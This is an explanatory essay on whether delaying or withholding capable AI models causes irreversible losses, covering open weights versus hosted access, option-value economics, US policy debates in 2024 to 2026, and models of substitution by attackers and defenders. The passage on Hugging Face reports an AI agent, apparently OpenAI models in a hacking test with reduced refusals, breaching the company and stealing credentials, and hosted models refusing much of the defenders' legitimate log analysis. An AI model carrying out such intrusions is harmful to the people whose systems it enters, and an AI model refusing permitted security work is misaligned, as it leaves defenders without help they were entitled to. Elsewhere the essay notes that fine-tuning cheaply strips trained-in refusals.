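# Irreversible costs of delaying access to capable AI systems

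## Withholding an AI model, and why it is called the reversible choice

A company that has trained a powerful AI model must decide who may use it and in what form. Some companies publish the whole model for anyone to download. Others keep it on their own computers and sell access. Occasionally, a company or government decides that the public should not have a model at all, at least for now. People who favour withholding models often argue that nobody can undo a release, whereas a company that has withheld a model can still release it a year later. Their critics answer that the delay has permanent effects too, since later access cannot bring back, for example, patients who died during that year or a line of research that a laboratory dropped.

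### Forms of access

A trained model is, physically, a very large file of numbers called weights. Training sets their values, and the values determine what the model does with whatever a user types in. Whoever has the file can run the model and can also alter it. A model has open weights when anyone may download the file. (This is less than "open source" in the older sense. Many "open" releases leave out the training data and the code, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel note in *Beyond the Binary* (2025), so outsiders can modify the model but can't rebuild it from scratch.)

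The main alternative is hosted access, in which the model stays on its owner's computers and users send it requests through a website or an API (a channel by which one program calls another). The owner can monitor requests, refuse them, cut off a customer or shut the service down. Vetted access is hosted access limited to people or organisations the owner has approved, such as security firms. In a staged release, the owner widens access step by step and checks for problems between steps. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model, which it published in four sizes over nine months (Solaiman, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, 2023). Solaiman also describes how Stability AI's staged release of its image generator Stable Diffusion went wrong in 2022, when the weights leaked 12 days after the company first offered it as a hosted model.

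Withholding a model means keeping its weights, or all use of it, from people who would otherwise have access. People use the word "delay" loosely for at least three things. A company can keep the weights closed while still selling hosted access, so most customers notice little and the loss falls on those who need the weights themselves. A company or government can also limit hosted use. The Next Web described one such case, in which a US export-control order in June 2026 led Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to switch off Claude Fable 5 worldwide. Or people can try to slow the development of new models. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that on 28 July 2026, 1,324 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

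The claim that release is irreversible is much stronger for weights than for the other two cases. An owner who opens hosted access and regrets it can close it again the same day. Closing it doesn't undo harm already done, and rivals may have used the model's outputs to train their own in the meantime, a practice called distillation. If developers pause before building a model, there is no finished model for anyone to release later. The familiar argument for withholding is essentially about weights, and applying it to hosted access or a pause requires extra premises.

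### The argument for waiting

Put together from the people who make it, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Once people have copied a model's weights, nobody can recall them.
2. Nobody knows in advance how dangerous a given model will turn out to be.
3. With time, researchers will learn more about the dangers, and defences against them will improve.
4. A developer that has withheld a model can still release it later.
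5. So, while the dangers remain uncertain, the developer should wait.

Economists call the thing that steps 3 and 4 appeal to option value: the extra worth of a choice that leaves room to act on what one learns later. (There is a formal theory of when waiting is worth it, which matters once both choices can destroy something.)

Hardly anyone disputes step 1. A company can take a file off Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, but users who already have it can pass it on by other routes. The French company Mistral, for example, released one of its models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central point of control. This example comes from the *Background* chapter of a 2024 report on open weights by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) states that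 there is no way to ensure that every copy receives safety updates. Users can also cheaply remove a model's trained-in refusals with a little further training.

Still, calling a release "irreversible" can overstate its permanence. The largest models need data-centre hardware to run, and NTIA observed that this makes legal takedown requests more effective against them than against small models. Any one set of weights also matters less as other developers publish stronger ones. But once one open model has a capability, that capability remains available to people who want to use it.

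Step 2 also has decent support. People keep improving a model after its release, with new tools and further training, so it may gain abilities that its safety tests never showed. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) gives this as one reason to test models thoroughly before publishing their weights, and treats release as irresponsible for models that could help create weapons of mass destruction. Özcan and colleagues add that the lack of a catastrophe so far is poor evidence of safety, because the models keep getting more capable.

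The problems start with steps 3 and 4. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) sets out a procedure for them that is sensible on paper: the developer offers the model through an API, looks for harmful features, perhaps does more safety training, and then publishes the weights if confident that they pose minimal systemic risk. But step 4 says only that the developer *can* publish later, not that it will. The leading American labs do not open even their older models, partly because they fear distillation, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. Step 3 depends on someone doing the learning, and some of that learning requires the weights.

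### The American review of 2024

That last point shaped the most thorough official report on the question, NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). President Biden ordered the report in October 2023 to examine the risks and benefits of powerful models with openly available weights. NTIA asked for public comments in February 2024, received 332, and published the report that July.

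One of the comments, *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* (Withers, 2024), came from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Withers called the release of weights "effectively irreversible" and thought US adversaries would in some ways benefit disproportionately, because countries with weaker models gain most from using someone else's and downloaded weights get around US limits on chip exports. He also saw drawbacks to withholding weights. Open weights let outside researchers study how a model's inner workings produce its behaviour, let firms adapt models to their own needs, and protect customers from losing a model when its provider retires it.

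The case for restriction in NTIA's *Policy Approaches* chapter is mostly that it would keep dangerous help from people who would use it, making biological weapons harder to design and leaving rival states less to build on. Against restriction, NTIA listed slower research into AI safety and security, less transparency, and the chance that investment and talent would move to more permissive countries. It also noted that restrictions in one country do little if others with the same capacity keep publishing.

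NTIA concluded that the evidence did not justify restrictions at the time but did not rule out a need for them later. In its *Recommendations* chapter, NTIA advises the government to monitor, build up its expertise, and keep the option of restricting future models.

This is the option-value argument again, and it comes out the other way. For a single model, waiting means not publishing, because publication ends the choice. For a government writing rules, NTIA thought, waiting meant *not restricting*, because a ban would have cut off the evidence needed to decide whether a ban made sense. Most research on what such models can do, it pointed out, uses models that developers have already released. Both versions tell the decision-maker to preserve the option and learn. They disagree about which option, and about who learns what from a model nobody outside the company can open up. (NTIA admitted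 an awkward corollary of its own approach: the evidence that would justify a restriction might turn up only after a model with the dangerous capability was out.)

The approach also depended on having time between a leading closed model gaining a capability and an open model matching it, a period NTIA called the "policymaking runway". That runway seems to have shortened, although Withers expected it might lengthen as training costs and secrecy grew. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes the gap as considerably narrower, and cites OpenAI tests from August 2025 in which the company's open model gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below its best closed model on questions about practical biological know-how. That is one test in one field. A short runway gives regulators less time to act, but it also means the world loses less when a company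 withholds a model, because people soon find a substitute, meaning another model or route that gives them a comparable capability.

### The objection

A government can lift a restriction on an AI model and restore access from that day on, but it can't undo the consequences of the period when access was restricted. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* recently raised this kind of worry, arguing that the greater present risk is the harm restriction would do to innovation and liberty.

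Critics of delay worry about four losses. People may die from diseases or other causes that earlier use of a capable model would have helped prevent. Researchers may lose their grant or team before they get the model, and never do the work they would have done with it. Companies and countries may lose their positions to competitors who kept going. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that the US would cede leadership in open models this way. Developers may also get out of the habit of sharing their work and not resume when the rules allow it.

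These losses differ in whether they continue after the delay ends. Suppose a town closes a bridge for six months to inspect it, and drivers lose twenty minutes a day taking the long way round. They never get that time back, but they stop losing more when the bridge reopens, and the bridge is then as useful as before. If the market on the far bank lost its customers during the closure and shut down, however, the bridge is less useful even after it reopens.

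The drivers' minutes are a cost of waiting, meaning benefits that people permanently miss during a delay, in an amount that stops growing when access opens. The dead market is a lasting loss, meaning a change during the delay that reduces the benefits later access can still bring. People confuse the two because both are permanent, but they affect the argument for withholding differently. A cost of waiting does not weaken step 4, because the later release is still worth what it would have been worth from that date. The question is then whether what is learned during the delay justifies the missed benefits. A lasting loss weakens step 4 itself, because it makes next year's release less valuable than it would otherwise have been.

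This distinction does not establish which kind of cost is worse. If a model would save a thousand lives a month, a year without it means twelve thousand more deaths. Those deaths are a cost of waiting in the strict sense, even if every later patient gets the full benefit, so "only a cost of waiting" should not be read as "small".

### The open-weights letter of July 2026

The dispute intensified in the summer of 2026. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces this to Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. While US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open models, 25 companies and organisations signed an open letter dated 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which the chip maker Nvidia published on its site.

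The signatories ask Washington to widen access to computing power for startups and researchers, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models that would stifle competition or push innovation abroad. They also want lawmakers to leave ordinary distillation alone and use narrower legal tools against unlawful copying. They concede that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They therefore accept step 1 but reject the conclusion, mainly for defensive reasons. They argue that if attackers have advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable strength, and that closed models can suffer breaches or fail in ways outsiders can't see.

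Anthropic did not sign. Three days later, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a statement on Anthropic's website that the company had never advocated a ban, and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He wants mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He disagrees with the letter about defence. In biology, he argued, a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while defending against it takes years even in the best case. The letter gives no evidence that would settle this, and Amodei is asking for tests that would. The answer may depend partly on substitutes. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, uses a mathematical model to show that restriction can delay defenders more than attackers when the attackers find replacements faster, but adds that this alone does not make release the better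 choice.

Companies on both sides have a financial interest in the outcome. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* pointed out that every additional model creates demand for the chips Nvidia sells. Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI and Fireworks AI, all on the later list of signatories, can host open models that someone else paid to train. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and Amodei acknowledged that a ban on Chinese open models would shield American AI companies from competition, but denied that this was ever his aim.

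Commercial interest does not predict the signatures perfectly, however. On launch day The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as the absentees with the most to gain from a crackdown. OpenAI and Google signed over the following weekend, although both offer mostly closed models. By 3 August Microsoft's copy of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) carried more than 270 names, SpaceX among them. (Signing was cheap. Nothing in the text commits a signatory to publish any weights.)

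No general American ban followed. In mid-October, the newsletter article *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) instead described a mix of procurement bans and technical defences against distillation. Dille (2026) reported in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* that on 2 December the Business Software Alliance was still pressing lawmakers to keep open weights available, citing lower AI costs among its reasons.

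## The arithmetic of waiting when both choices can lose something for good

The case for withholding a model rests on reasoning from environmental economics, where the irreversible act was usually building on land or polluting it. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, looked at a plan for a ring road around Paris that threatened public forest. Planners can't undo felling the trees, but if they leave them standing, they can still build the road a few years later. Henry proved that planners who replace every uncertain quantity with its average and then compare costs and benefits in the usual way will choose the irreversible option more often than they should. This is true even if they have no particular dislike of risk.

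Planners who wait won't have to decide based on an average, because by then they will know more about how much people value the forest. They can build the road if people value the forest little and leave the forest alone if people value it a great deal. Planners who build at once have a road in both cases, even if they later badly want the forest back. Option value is the value of being able to choose after learning more.

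In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher similarly concluded that efficient policy on activities that damage nature "will generally involve some restriction of the activity".

The result holds only if the future benefits are uncertain, the act is irreversible, and the decision-maker may learn something before choosing again (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002, *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*). If the act is reversible, one can go ahead and correct the mistake later. If nobody learns anything, the planners face the same choice next year and have lost a year's use of the road. The 1974 proofs also assume either an all-or-nothing choice or benefits that rise linearly with the amount built.

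Even when all of this holds, the result gives only the direction in which expecting better information can shift a choice, and waiting can still lose too much to be worthwhile. As Narain and colleagues define it, someone who expects better information will choose something at least as close to the most flexible option as they would with poorer information.

Developers rarely face an all-or-nothing choice, since they can offer hosted or vetted access as well as weights, and the theory is less clear about graded choices. Narain and colleagues discuss a firm that buys machinery before it knows the price of its product and hires workers afterwards. The prospect of learning the price makes the firm buy fewer machines if workers can easily do the machines' job, and more if they can't. Some economists took cases like this as evidence that the irreversibility effect often fails, but Narain and colleagues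 think the real exceptions are rare. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* offers a more practical test, under which the effect holds if information is worth more to people who have more room to act on it.

### Publishing now or in a year

Suppose a company has finished a model and must decide whether to publish the weights now or in a year. The numbers below are invented, and their units are arbitrary.

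- Publishing now brings benefits of b = 5 during the year.
- With probability p = 0.1 the model is harmful, and publishing it causes a permanent net loss of L = 100.
- Otherwise the model is harmless and will be worth V = 50 after the year is over.
- If the model is harmful, a year of testing reveals this with probability q.

Assume for now that the tests never condemn a harmless model, and that the company publishes at the end of the year unless they find harm. The two choices are then worth:

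Publish now: b + (1 − p)V − pL = 5 + 45 − 10 = 40

Wait: (1 − p)V − p(1 − q)L, which is 45 if q = 1

An ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports publishing now because 40 is greater than zero. Publishing now is better than never publishing, but the analysis leaves out the option of waiting, which is better by another 5 if the tests are perfect.

Subtracting one line from the other gives a simple rule. Waiting wins when

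qpL > b

The left side is the option value, the expected harm that testing prevents, which is 10 when q = 1. The right side is the benefit missed during the year, b = 5. If the tests catch only half of harmful models (q = 0.5), the option value falls to 5 and the choices tie. If they catch none, waiting is worse by 5.

So the argument for waiting depends heavily on q, and q depends on what people do during the year. If a company withholds its model and assigns nobody to test it, q is near zero. This is easy to overlook because the theory assumes that information arrives whatever the decision-maker chooses. With AI models, some information arrives only after release, since researchers learn partly from published weights, as NTIA noted. That learning comes too late to change the decision about those models, but it can inform the decision about the next one.

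The same reasoning limits how long to wait. Suppose the first year of tests would catch 90% of harmful models and a second year would catch the rest. The first year is worth 9, against a loss of 5 from the delay. The second adds only 1, against a further loss of nearly 5, so the company should wait one year and then decide. Almost any extension would teach the company more, so that alone isn't enough to justify one.

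L should include only the harm that withholding the model would prevent. If an attacker can get a similar model elsewhere next month, most of the harm counted in the 100 would happen anyway. Commey's model makes this kind of correction.

The calculation so far assumes that the tests never wrongly identify a harmless model as harmful. If they do so 10% of the time and the company then never publishes the model, waiting loses a further 0.1 × 0.9 × 50 = 4.5, which reduces its advantage from 5 to 0.5. The same loss applies if the model passes the tests but the company fails to publish it for some other reason.

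### Benefits missed during the wait

Bernanke's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980) included the benefits missed by waiting in an economic rule for when to invest. Under this rule, a firm should make an irreversible investment only when deferring it costs more than the firm expects to gain by waiting.

The standard textbook, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), treats the chance to invest like a call option, the right to buy a share at a fixed price. Someone holding the option can wait to see where the share price goes, but shareholders get the dividends in the meantime, so bigger dividends give a stronger reason to buy now.

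In the textbook model, a firm should invest once the project is worth β/(β − 1) times what it costs. β is the number above 1 that solves

½σ²β(β − 1) + μβ − r = 0

where r is the discount rate, σ measures how much the project's value swings from year to year, and μ is its expected growth. The income forgone by waiting, as a share of the project's value, is r − μ per year. Take r = 4% and σ = 20%. If the project would pay 4% of its value a year, the firm should hold out until it is worth twice its cost. If it would pay 8%, the hurdle drops to about 1.4 times the cost, and if it would pay only 1%, the hurdle is more than 6 times.

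High income therefore greatly reduces the reward for waiting, but the hurdle stays above 1 as long as the project's value is uncertain and the investment is irreversible. In the publication example, b corresponds to the dividend. With perfect tests, the option to wait is worth 10 before subtracting b, so waiting is still better by 1 if b rises from 5 to 9, but publishing is better by 1 if b rises to 11.

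### When waiting also destroys something

So far we have assumed that only one of the choices does permanent damage. Climate policy made that assumption hard to keep. Burning more coal adds carbon dioxide that will stay in the air for a very long time, but a country that scraps its coal plants can't get its money back if warming turns out to be mild.

Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, studied how uncertainty may be a reason either to emit less today, because the damage could be irreversible, or to spend less on pollution control, because the equipment could turn out to be a waste. Pindyck (1998) summarises Kolstad's results in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*. If pollution control has no sunk costs (money nobody can recover) and the pollutant never goes away, faster learning means lower emissions now. If some of the costs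 are sunk, faster learning can mean either higher or lower emissions now.

*Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) gives a numerical example. A policy would end emissions of 300,000 tons a year at a sunk cost of $2 billion. Each ton in the environment is expected to do $20 of damage a year, and 2% of the pollutant breaks down annually. Society can adopt the policy now or wait ten years, when it will learn whether the damage is $10 or $30 a ton, each equally likely. In a conventional analysis with a 4% discount rate, the policy has a net benefit of $0.5 billion, so society should adopt it now.

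Pindyck then compares adopting now with waiting. Waiting postpones the $2 billion cost and may avoid it altogether, a benefit he values at $1.330 billion. Adopting now prevents pollution that would otherwise build up, which is worth $1.243 billion. Waiting is better by $87 million. But if only 1% of the pollutant breaks down each year, so that the damage lasts longer, adopting now is better by $162 million.

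In another version of the example, society can cancel the policy after ten years and recover part of its cost. If it can recover 90%, adopting now is better than waiting by $98 million, even at the original 2% breakdown rate. Waiting is better if society can recover less than about 75%.

This version applies most directly to AI, with a restriction on a model replacing the environmental policy. A government has good reason to impose the restriction early if lifting it later would recover nearly everything lost, but it needs better evidence first if the restriction would do a lot of permanent damage.

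Pindyck also noticed that waiting becomes more attractive when the possible outcomes are further apart, even if their average stays the same. With damages of $0 or $40 a ton instead of $10 or $30, waiting is better by $506 million. Only the low-damage outcome produces this effect, because it is the one in which society would regret having spent the money. He calls this a "good news principle", after Bernanke's "bad news principle" for investment. The bad-news version explains why V dropped out of the inequality above. If the model is harmless, the company publishes it under either plan, so V doesn't affect the choice between them, at least as long as waiting doesn't reduce it.

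A related, counterintuitive result in Pindyck's 1998 paper is that the more uncertain the damage, the longer society should put off the policy that prevents it. (*A remark on R.S. Pindyck* later corrected his solution for quadratic environmental costs but confirmed the linear case, where the result also holds.) He reasons that adopting the policy commits society to lower emissions permanently, while waiting another month commits it only to that month's pollution, and the smaller commitment is better while society is still learning about the damage.

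For a company with a finished model, the smaller commitment is to withhold it for another month. For a government considering a ban, it may be to go another month without one, as NTIA reasoned. But months without a ban are less alike than months of pollution, because any one of them might be the month when someone publishes the one model that really mattered.

### Adding the lasting loss

To put the other kind of irreversibility into the publication example, suppose that a year's wait does lasting damage S if the model is harmless. Perhaps the people who would have used it best have moved on to other work. Later publication is then worth V − S instead of V, and waiting is worth

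(1 − p)(V − S) − p(1 − q)L

Subtracting the value of publishing now, as before, gives the full condition. Waiting wins when

qpL > b + (1 − p)S

S carries the factor (1 − p) because, if the model is harmful, there was no later benefit for the wait to damage.

| Share of harmful models caught (q) | Lasting loss (S) | Publish now | Wait | Advantage of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 40 | 45 | +5 |
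| 1 | 4 | 40 | 41.4 | +1.4 |
| 1 | 8 | 40 | 37.8 | −2.2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 0 |

With perfect tests, the choices break even at S = 5/0.9, or about 5.6, which is a ninth of what the harmless model would have been worth. A fairly modest lasting loss can therefore reverse a decision that was based on a possible loss of 100. The ninth comes from invented numbers, so it isn't an estimate for any actual model.

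In the inequality, b and S are on the same side and have much the same effect. A critic could win the argument by showing either that b is really 11 or that S is 8. But missed benefits only make waiting less attractive, which the standard model already accounts for. However large they are, the company can still publish a model worth 50 next year if it proves harmless.

Only a lasting loss, S, weakens the asymmetry between publishing and withholding, because it reduces the value of publishing later. Withholding still keeps the choice open, since the company can publish next year. But if S = 8, publishing will then be worth 42, and if S = 50, it will be worth nothing.

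It's also easy to count the same loss in both b and S. If a research project starts a year late and then runs as planned, the missing year belongs in b. If the team has broken up and the project never runs, the benefits it would have produced within the year belong in b, and those it would have produced afterward belong in S.

### Size and permanence

One could object that the size of the losses matters more than whether they are permanent, and this is largely right. The inequality contains only probabilities and amounts, with no extra weight for permanence. If L were 40 instead of 100, waiting would be worse by 1 even if the tests were perfect, waiting caused no lasting loss, and the loss of 40 were permanent. A large enough loss from waiting also outweighs a small lasting loss.

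The size of a loss depends partly on whether anyone can stop it. Suppose two companies each have a model that, if harmful, would do 10 units of damage a year for ten years unless somebody intervened, for a forecast total of 100. One company publishes its model's weights and can't get them back, so the whole 100 is at stake and, if its tests are perfect, it should wait. The other offers its model only through hosted access and can switch it off after a year, when the harm has become clear, so only 10 units are at stake. The probability of that loss is 0.1. Waiting would prevent an average loss of 1 unit but cause a loss of 5, so the second company should open access now.

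The reply therefore works only if "size" means the damage that remains after people have done what they can to stop it. That measure already accounts for irreversibility, so adding a premium for it afterwards would count it twice. Anyone who uses the raw forecast of 100 for both models will treat them alike and misjudge one of them.

### Irreversible harm in law

Lawmakers often write irreversibility into rules without saying what they mean by it. The US National Environmental Policy Act, for instance, requires federal agencies to discuss "any irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources" involved in a proposed action. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that in one sense every loss is irreversible, because time runs only one way. A man who plays tennis instead of working never gets the afternoon back. If an oil project in Alaska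 starts five years late, people go without its oil for those five years.

Sunstein thinks the word "irreversible" is useful only in two narrower senses. The first is option value. Regulators who don't know how large or how likely an irreversible loss will be should pay something now to keep the ability to prevent it. He calls this the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, and in *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018) he describes it as paying a premium to freeze the status quo while new information comes in. The second sense concerns losses that differ in kind, such as the extinction of a species, which people can't make up for by having more of something else.

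Getting the Alaskan oil later is a drawback of waiting. A regulator who follows the option-value principle would weigh it, but not as a reason to keep options open. Some complaints about delayed AI are similar, since people get the same benefit some years late.

In the arithmetic, deaths during a delay go into b along with the late oil, but they are surely a different kind of loss. The inequality works only if someone has put lives, money and disasters into common units, and Sunstein's second sense gives no way to do that. He says it doesn't point to any particular policy and only calls for a certain way of thinking about the problem.

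The option-value principle also works poorly when S is large. It tells regulators to accept some loss to keep things as they are, but in that case keeping things as they are does the permanent damage. A regulator can still compare the two losses, as in the table, but can't settle the matter by asking which choice is the precautionary one.

### Firms that would have waited anyway

The example treated b as a fixed sum that begins to arrive on the day of publication. For business users, b depends on how soon they would use a new model, and some have good reasons to hold back. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a firm that can install an AI system now, run a limited pilot, or wait for the next generation of models and then decide. Full installation has a large sunk cost. A pilot costs much less and brings in no operating income, but the firm learns how to use AI, which makes a later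 installation more valuable. Waiting is free, but the firm learns nothing about its own operations.

The comparison depends heavily on how easily the firm can upgrade. In one of Tewari's cases, the best available models stand at 1 today and he expects them to reach 1.8 in the next period. A system installed today would gain only a fifth of that improvement, because the firm has built its workflow around the old model. In this case, installing now is worth −0.098, waiting 0.014 and the pilot 0.117.

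Suppose that progress is faster and the expected level is 2.4. Installing improves to 0.016, but waiting improves to 0.160, so waiting's lead grows from 0.112 to 0.144. Better future models make AI more valuable to the firm, but they also make today's system worse to be stuck with. Tewari calls this the "AI waiting paradox".

Whether faster progress favours waiting over installing depends on how much of that progress the firm's system will capture. With his numbers, if the system captures a fifth, faster progress favours waiting whenever there is more than a 25% chance that installing later will be worthwhile. If it captures four-fifths, faster progress never favours waiting, and at an expected level of 1.8 the firm should install at once, for a value of 0.358.

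Running the pilot is better than waiting when it costs less than the value it is expected to add to the later decision. That value is about 0.22 in the slower case and about 0.69 in the faster one, and the pilot costs 0.12, so it is worth running in both. Rapid progress can therefore be a reason both to delay the large commitment and to start experimenting sooner.

These values are illustrations, not estimates of what real firms earn. Tewari works for Omega Venture Partners, which invests in AI, and he acknowledges that the firm may hold investments his themes affect. His model leaves out most effects of competition, though users can subtract a cost from the value of waiting or piloting when a late start would lose customers.

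Despite those limits, the model helps estimate what firms lose under a restriction. A firm that was going to wait anyway loses nothing if the restriction ends in time. If the restriction forces a firm to wait when it would have run a pilot, the firm loses 0.103 in the slower case and 0.566 in the faster one. It enters the next period without the skills the pilot would have given it. That loss may be lasting, but the model has only two periods, so it can't distinguish a firm that never catches up from one that runs its pilot a year late.

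The firm may also be able to run the pilot on an older or weaker model. Tewari wants pilots to build skills that stay useful when the model changes, such as organizing the firm's data and judging the quality of output. A firm can learn much of that without the newest model, so it loses less from a restriction on that model than these figures suggest.

Developers can run something like a pilot too. In the earlier example of the company with a finished model, where there is no lasting loss and in-house tests catch half of harmful models, publishing and waiting are both worth 40. If the company instead gives vetted users access for the year, they get 2 of the 5 units of benefit. They also try things the company's own testers wouldn't think of, which raises the chance of catching a harmful model from 0.5 to 0.8. This option is worth 2 + 45 − 2 = 45, which is 5 more than either publishing or waiting.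 The calculation assumes that the vetted users do no serious harm and that nobody steals the weights in the meantime.

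## Who loses access under a restriction, and for how long

In the last example, a company did best by limiting its model to vetted users for a year. Everyone else had to go without it. Some of them could switch to a similar model and lose little, but others had no alternative.

The loss also depends on what the restriction covers. Customers lost Claude Fable 5 entirely when Anthropic switched it off in June 2026, but people who still have hosted access to a model lose only the uses that hosted access doesn't allow.

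### What customers can't do with hosted access

A hospital that uses a hosted model on patient records sends them to another company, but it can keep them in-house by running an open-weight model on its own machines. Local use also has the advantages Withers listed, such as being able to adapt the model and keep it after its provider retires it. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) add in *Beyond Release* that hosted models can change without notice, although some providers let customers fine-tune them (train them further for a particular job).

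The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, needs model weights for some of its safety research, according to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026).

Open weights are of little direct use to people who can't run them. Solaiman and colleagues estimated in early 2025 that the chips needed to run Meta's Llama 3.1 405B would cost at least $200,000, or $300,000 at the model's original numerical precision. Commey notes that Moonshot, a Chinese company, recommends at least 64 AI chips to run its Kimi K3 model. Smaller models need much less hardware, and some run on a personal computer.

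Most small organisations would therefore rent an open model from a hosting company. They don't get the privacy of a local machine, but they can change hosts if the price goes up or the service closes. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one host, Fireworks, already processes over 40 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. That is twice what OpenAI's API handled at the end of March, though the two figures are months apart and come from the companies themselves. Other firms adapt models to their own documents. PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready* reports that Ramp and EY are tuning Nvidia's open models for financial documents.

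Open models can also be much cheaper. AISI compared pairs of models on cybersecurity tasks that both models solved every time. The open model GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6. DeepSeek V4-Pro, also an open model, cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5. These amounts use advertised prices and leave out staff and equipment, so a firm that ran the open models itself might save less.

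Customers keep these savings if a developer withholds one new set of weights, because they can still use existing open models. They would lose the savings only under a rule against open weights in general. Many customers may not need the newest weights anyway. RedMonk, a research firm, argued in September 2026 that what matters is whether a model is good enough for the job, and that open models had reached that point by April, or July at the latest. The Japanese trade site @IT reported this argument in *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*.

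### Hugging Face and the blocked requests

Hosted providers also refuse some kinds of work, as happened to Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, during a cyberattack in July 2026. The attack ran from 9 to 13 July (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, an AI agent used a malicious dataset to get into the company's systems, where it stole credentials and reached some internal data.

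The security team needed to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events to find out what the agent had done. It first tried leading commercial models through their APIs. The log was full of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. Hugging Face says that AI analysis let it finish in hours work that usually takes days, and that running the model locally kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials in-house.

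The company later named the hosted models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Forlini reports that they "refused a large part of that work". On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack during an internal test of their hacking ability, for which it had reduced their refusals. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its vetted-access programme for security work after Hugging Face had contained the attack.

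People drew different lessons from this episode. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, said there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that open models "let us do that work without asking anyone's permission". *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reports both comments and notes that Delangue's business depends on open models. In its more cautious written account, Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack, and says that the episode is no argument against safety measures on hosted models.

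The episode is good evidence that filters can obstruct a defender in a real emergency, but it says little about how much a defender typically loses. Hugging Face had the staff and hardware to run GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released about a month earlier. A company without them might have been stuck. Commey adds that nobody has measured how often filters block legitimate security work or how long it takes to get an exception. (Biologists could face the same difficulty, since a question about how a virus spreads might come from a vaccine laboratory or from someone planning an attack.)

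Commey suggests two remedies that don't require publishing the weights. One is an emergency mode in which a provider lifts its filters for identified responders, logs what they do and reviews it afterwards. That would end the refusals, but the responders would still have to send stolen credentials to an outside company. The other is to give responders' organisations a vetted model to run on their own machines, which would keep the credentials private.

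### Attackers and defenders looking for a substitute

Commey models what happens when two groups lose access to an AI system and both look for a substitute. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, may steal the weights, copy the system by distillation, buy access through intermediaries or use a comparable foreign system. Defenders, the many software maintainers and organisations that would use the system for protection, often can't use those routes.

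Each group finds a substitute at a random time. The rate is λS a year for adversaries and λD for defenders, so the average waits are 1/λS and 1/λD years. In the baseline, λS = 0.95 and λD = 0.70, which gives average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. A group's chance of finding a substitute in the next month does not depend on how long it has already searched.

The model also discounts the future at a rate ρ = 0.35, so that access a year from now counts for about 70% as much as access today. With discounting, the time a group loses because of the restriction is

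1/(λ + ρ)

Adversaries lose 1/(0.95 + 0.35) = 0.77 discounted years of access, and defenders lose 1/(0.70 + 0.35) = 0.95. The restriction therefore gives adversaries an advantage of about 0.18 discounted years, or a little over two months. Because λ is in the denominator, the group that finds substitutes faster loses less time, so a restriction favors adversaries exactly when λS is greater than λD.

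This is an average, and at the baseline rates defenders still get a substitute first about 42% of the time. The restriction also delays adversaries by more than a year on average, which could be worthwhile even if defenders wait longer.

A release today would make a difference a year from now only to those who would still lack a substitute under the restriction. Adversaries would have a 39% chance of still lacking one, and defenders a 50% chance. If the model is equally useful to both, the release adds more to what defenders can do. In one of Commey's examples, however, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders (λS = 2, λD = 0.5), but the model is five times as useful to adversaries. The release then adds 0.677 units of capability for adversaries and 0.607 for defenders.

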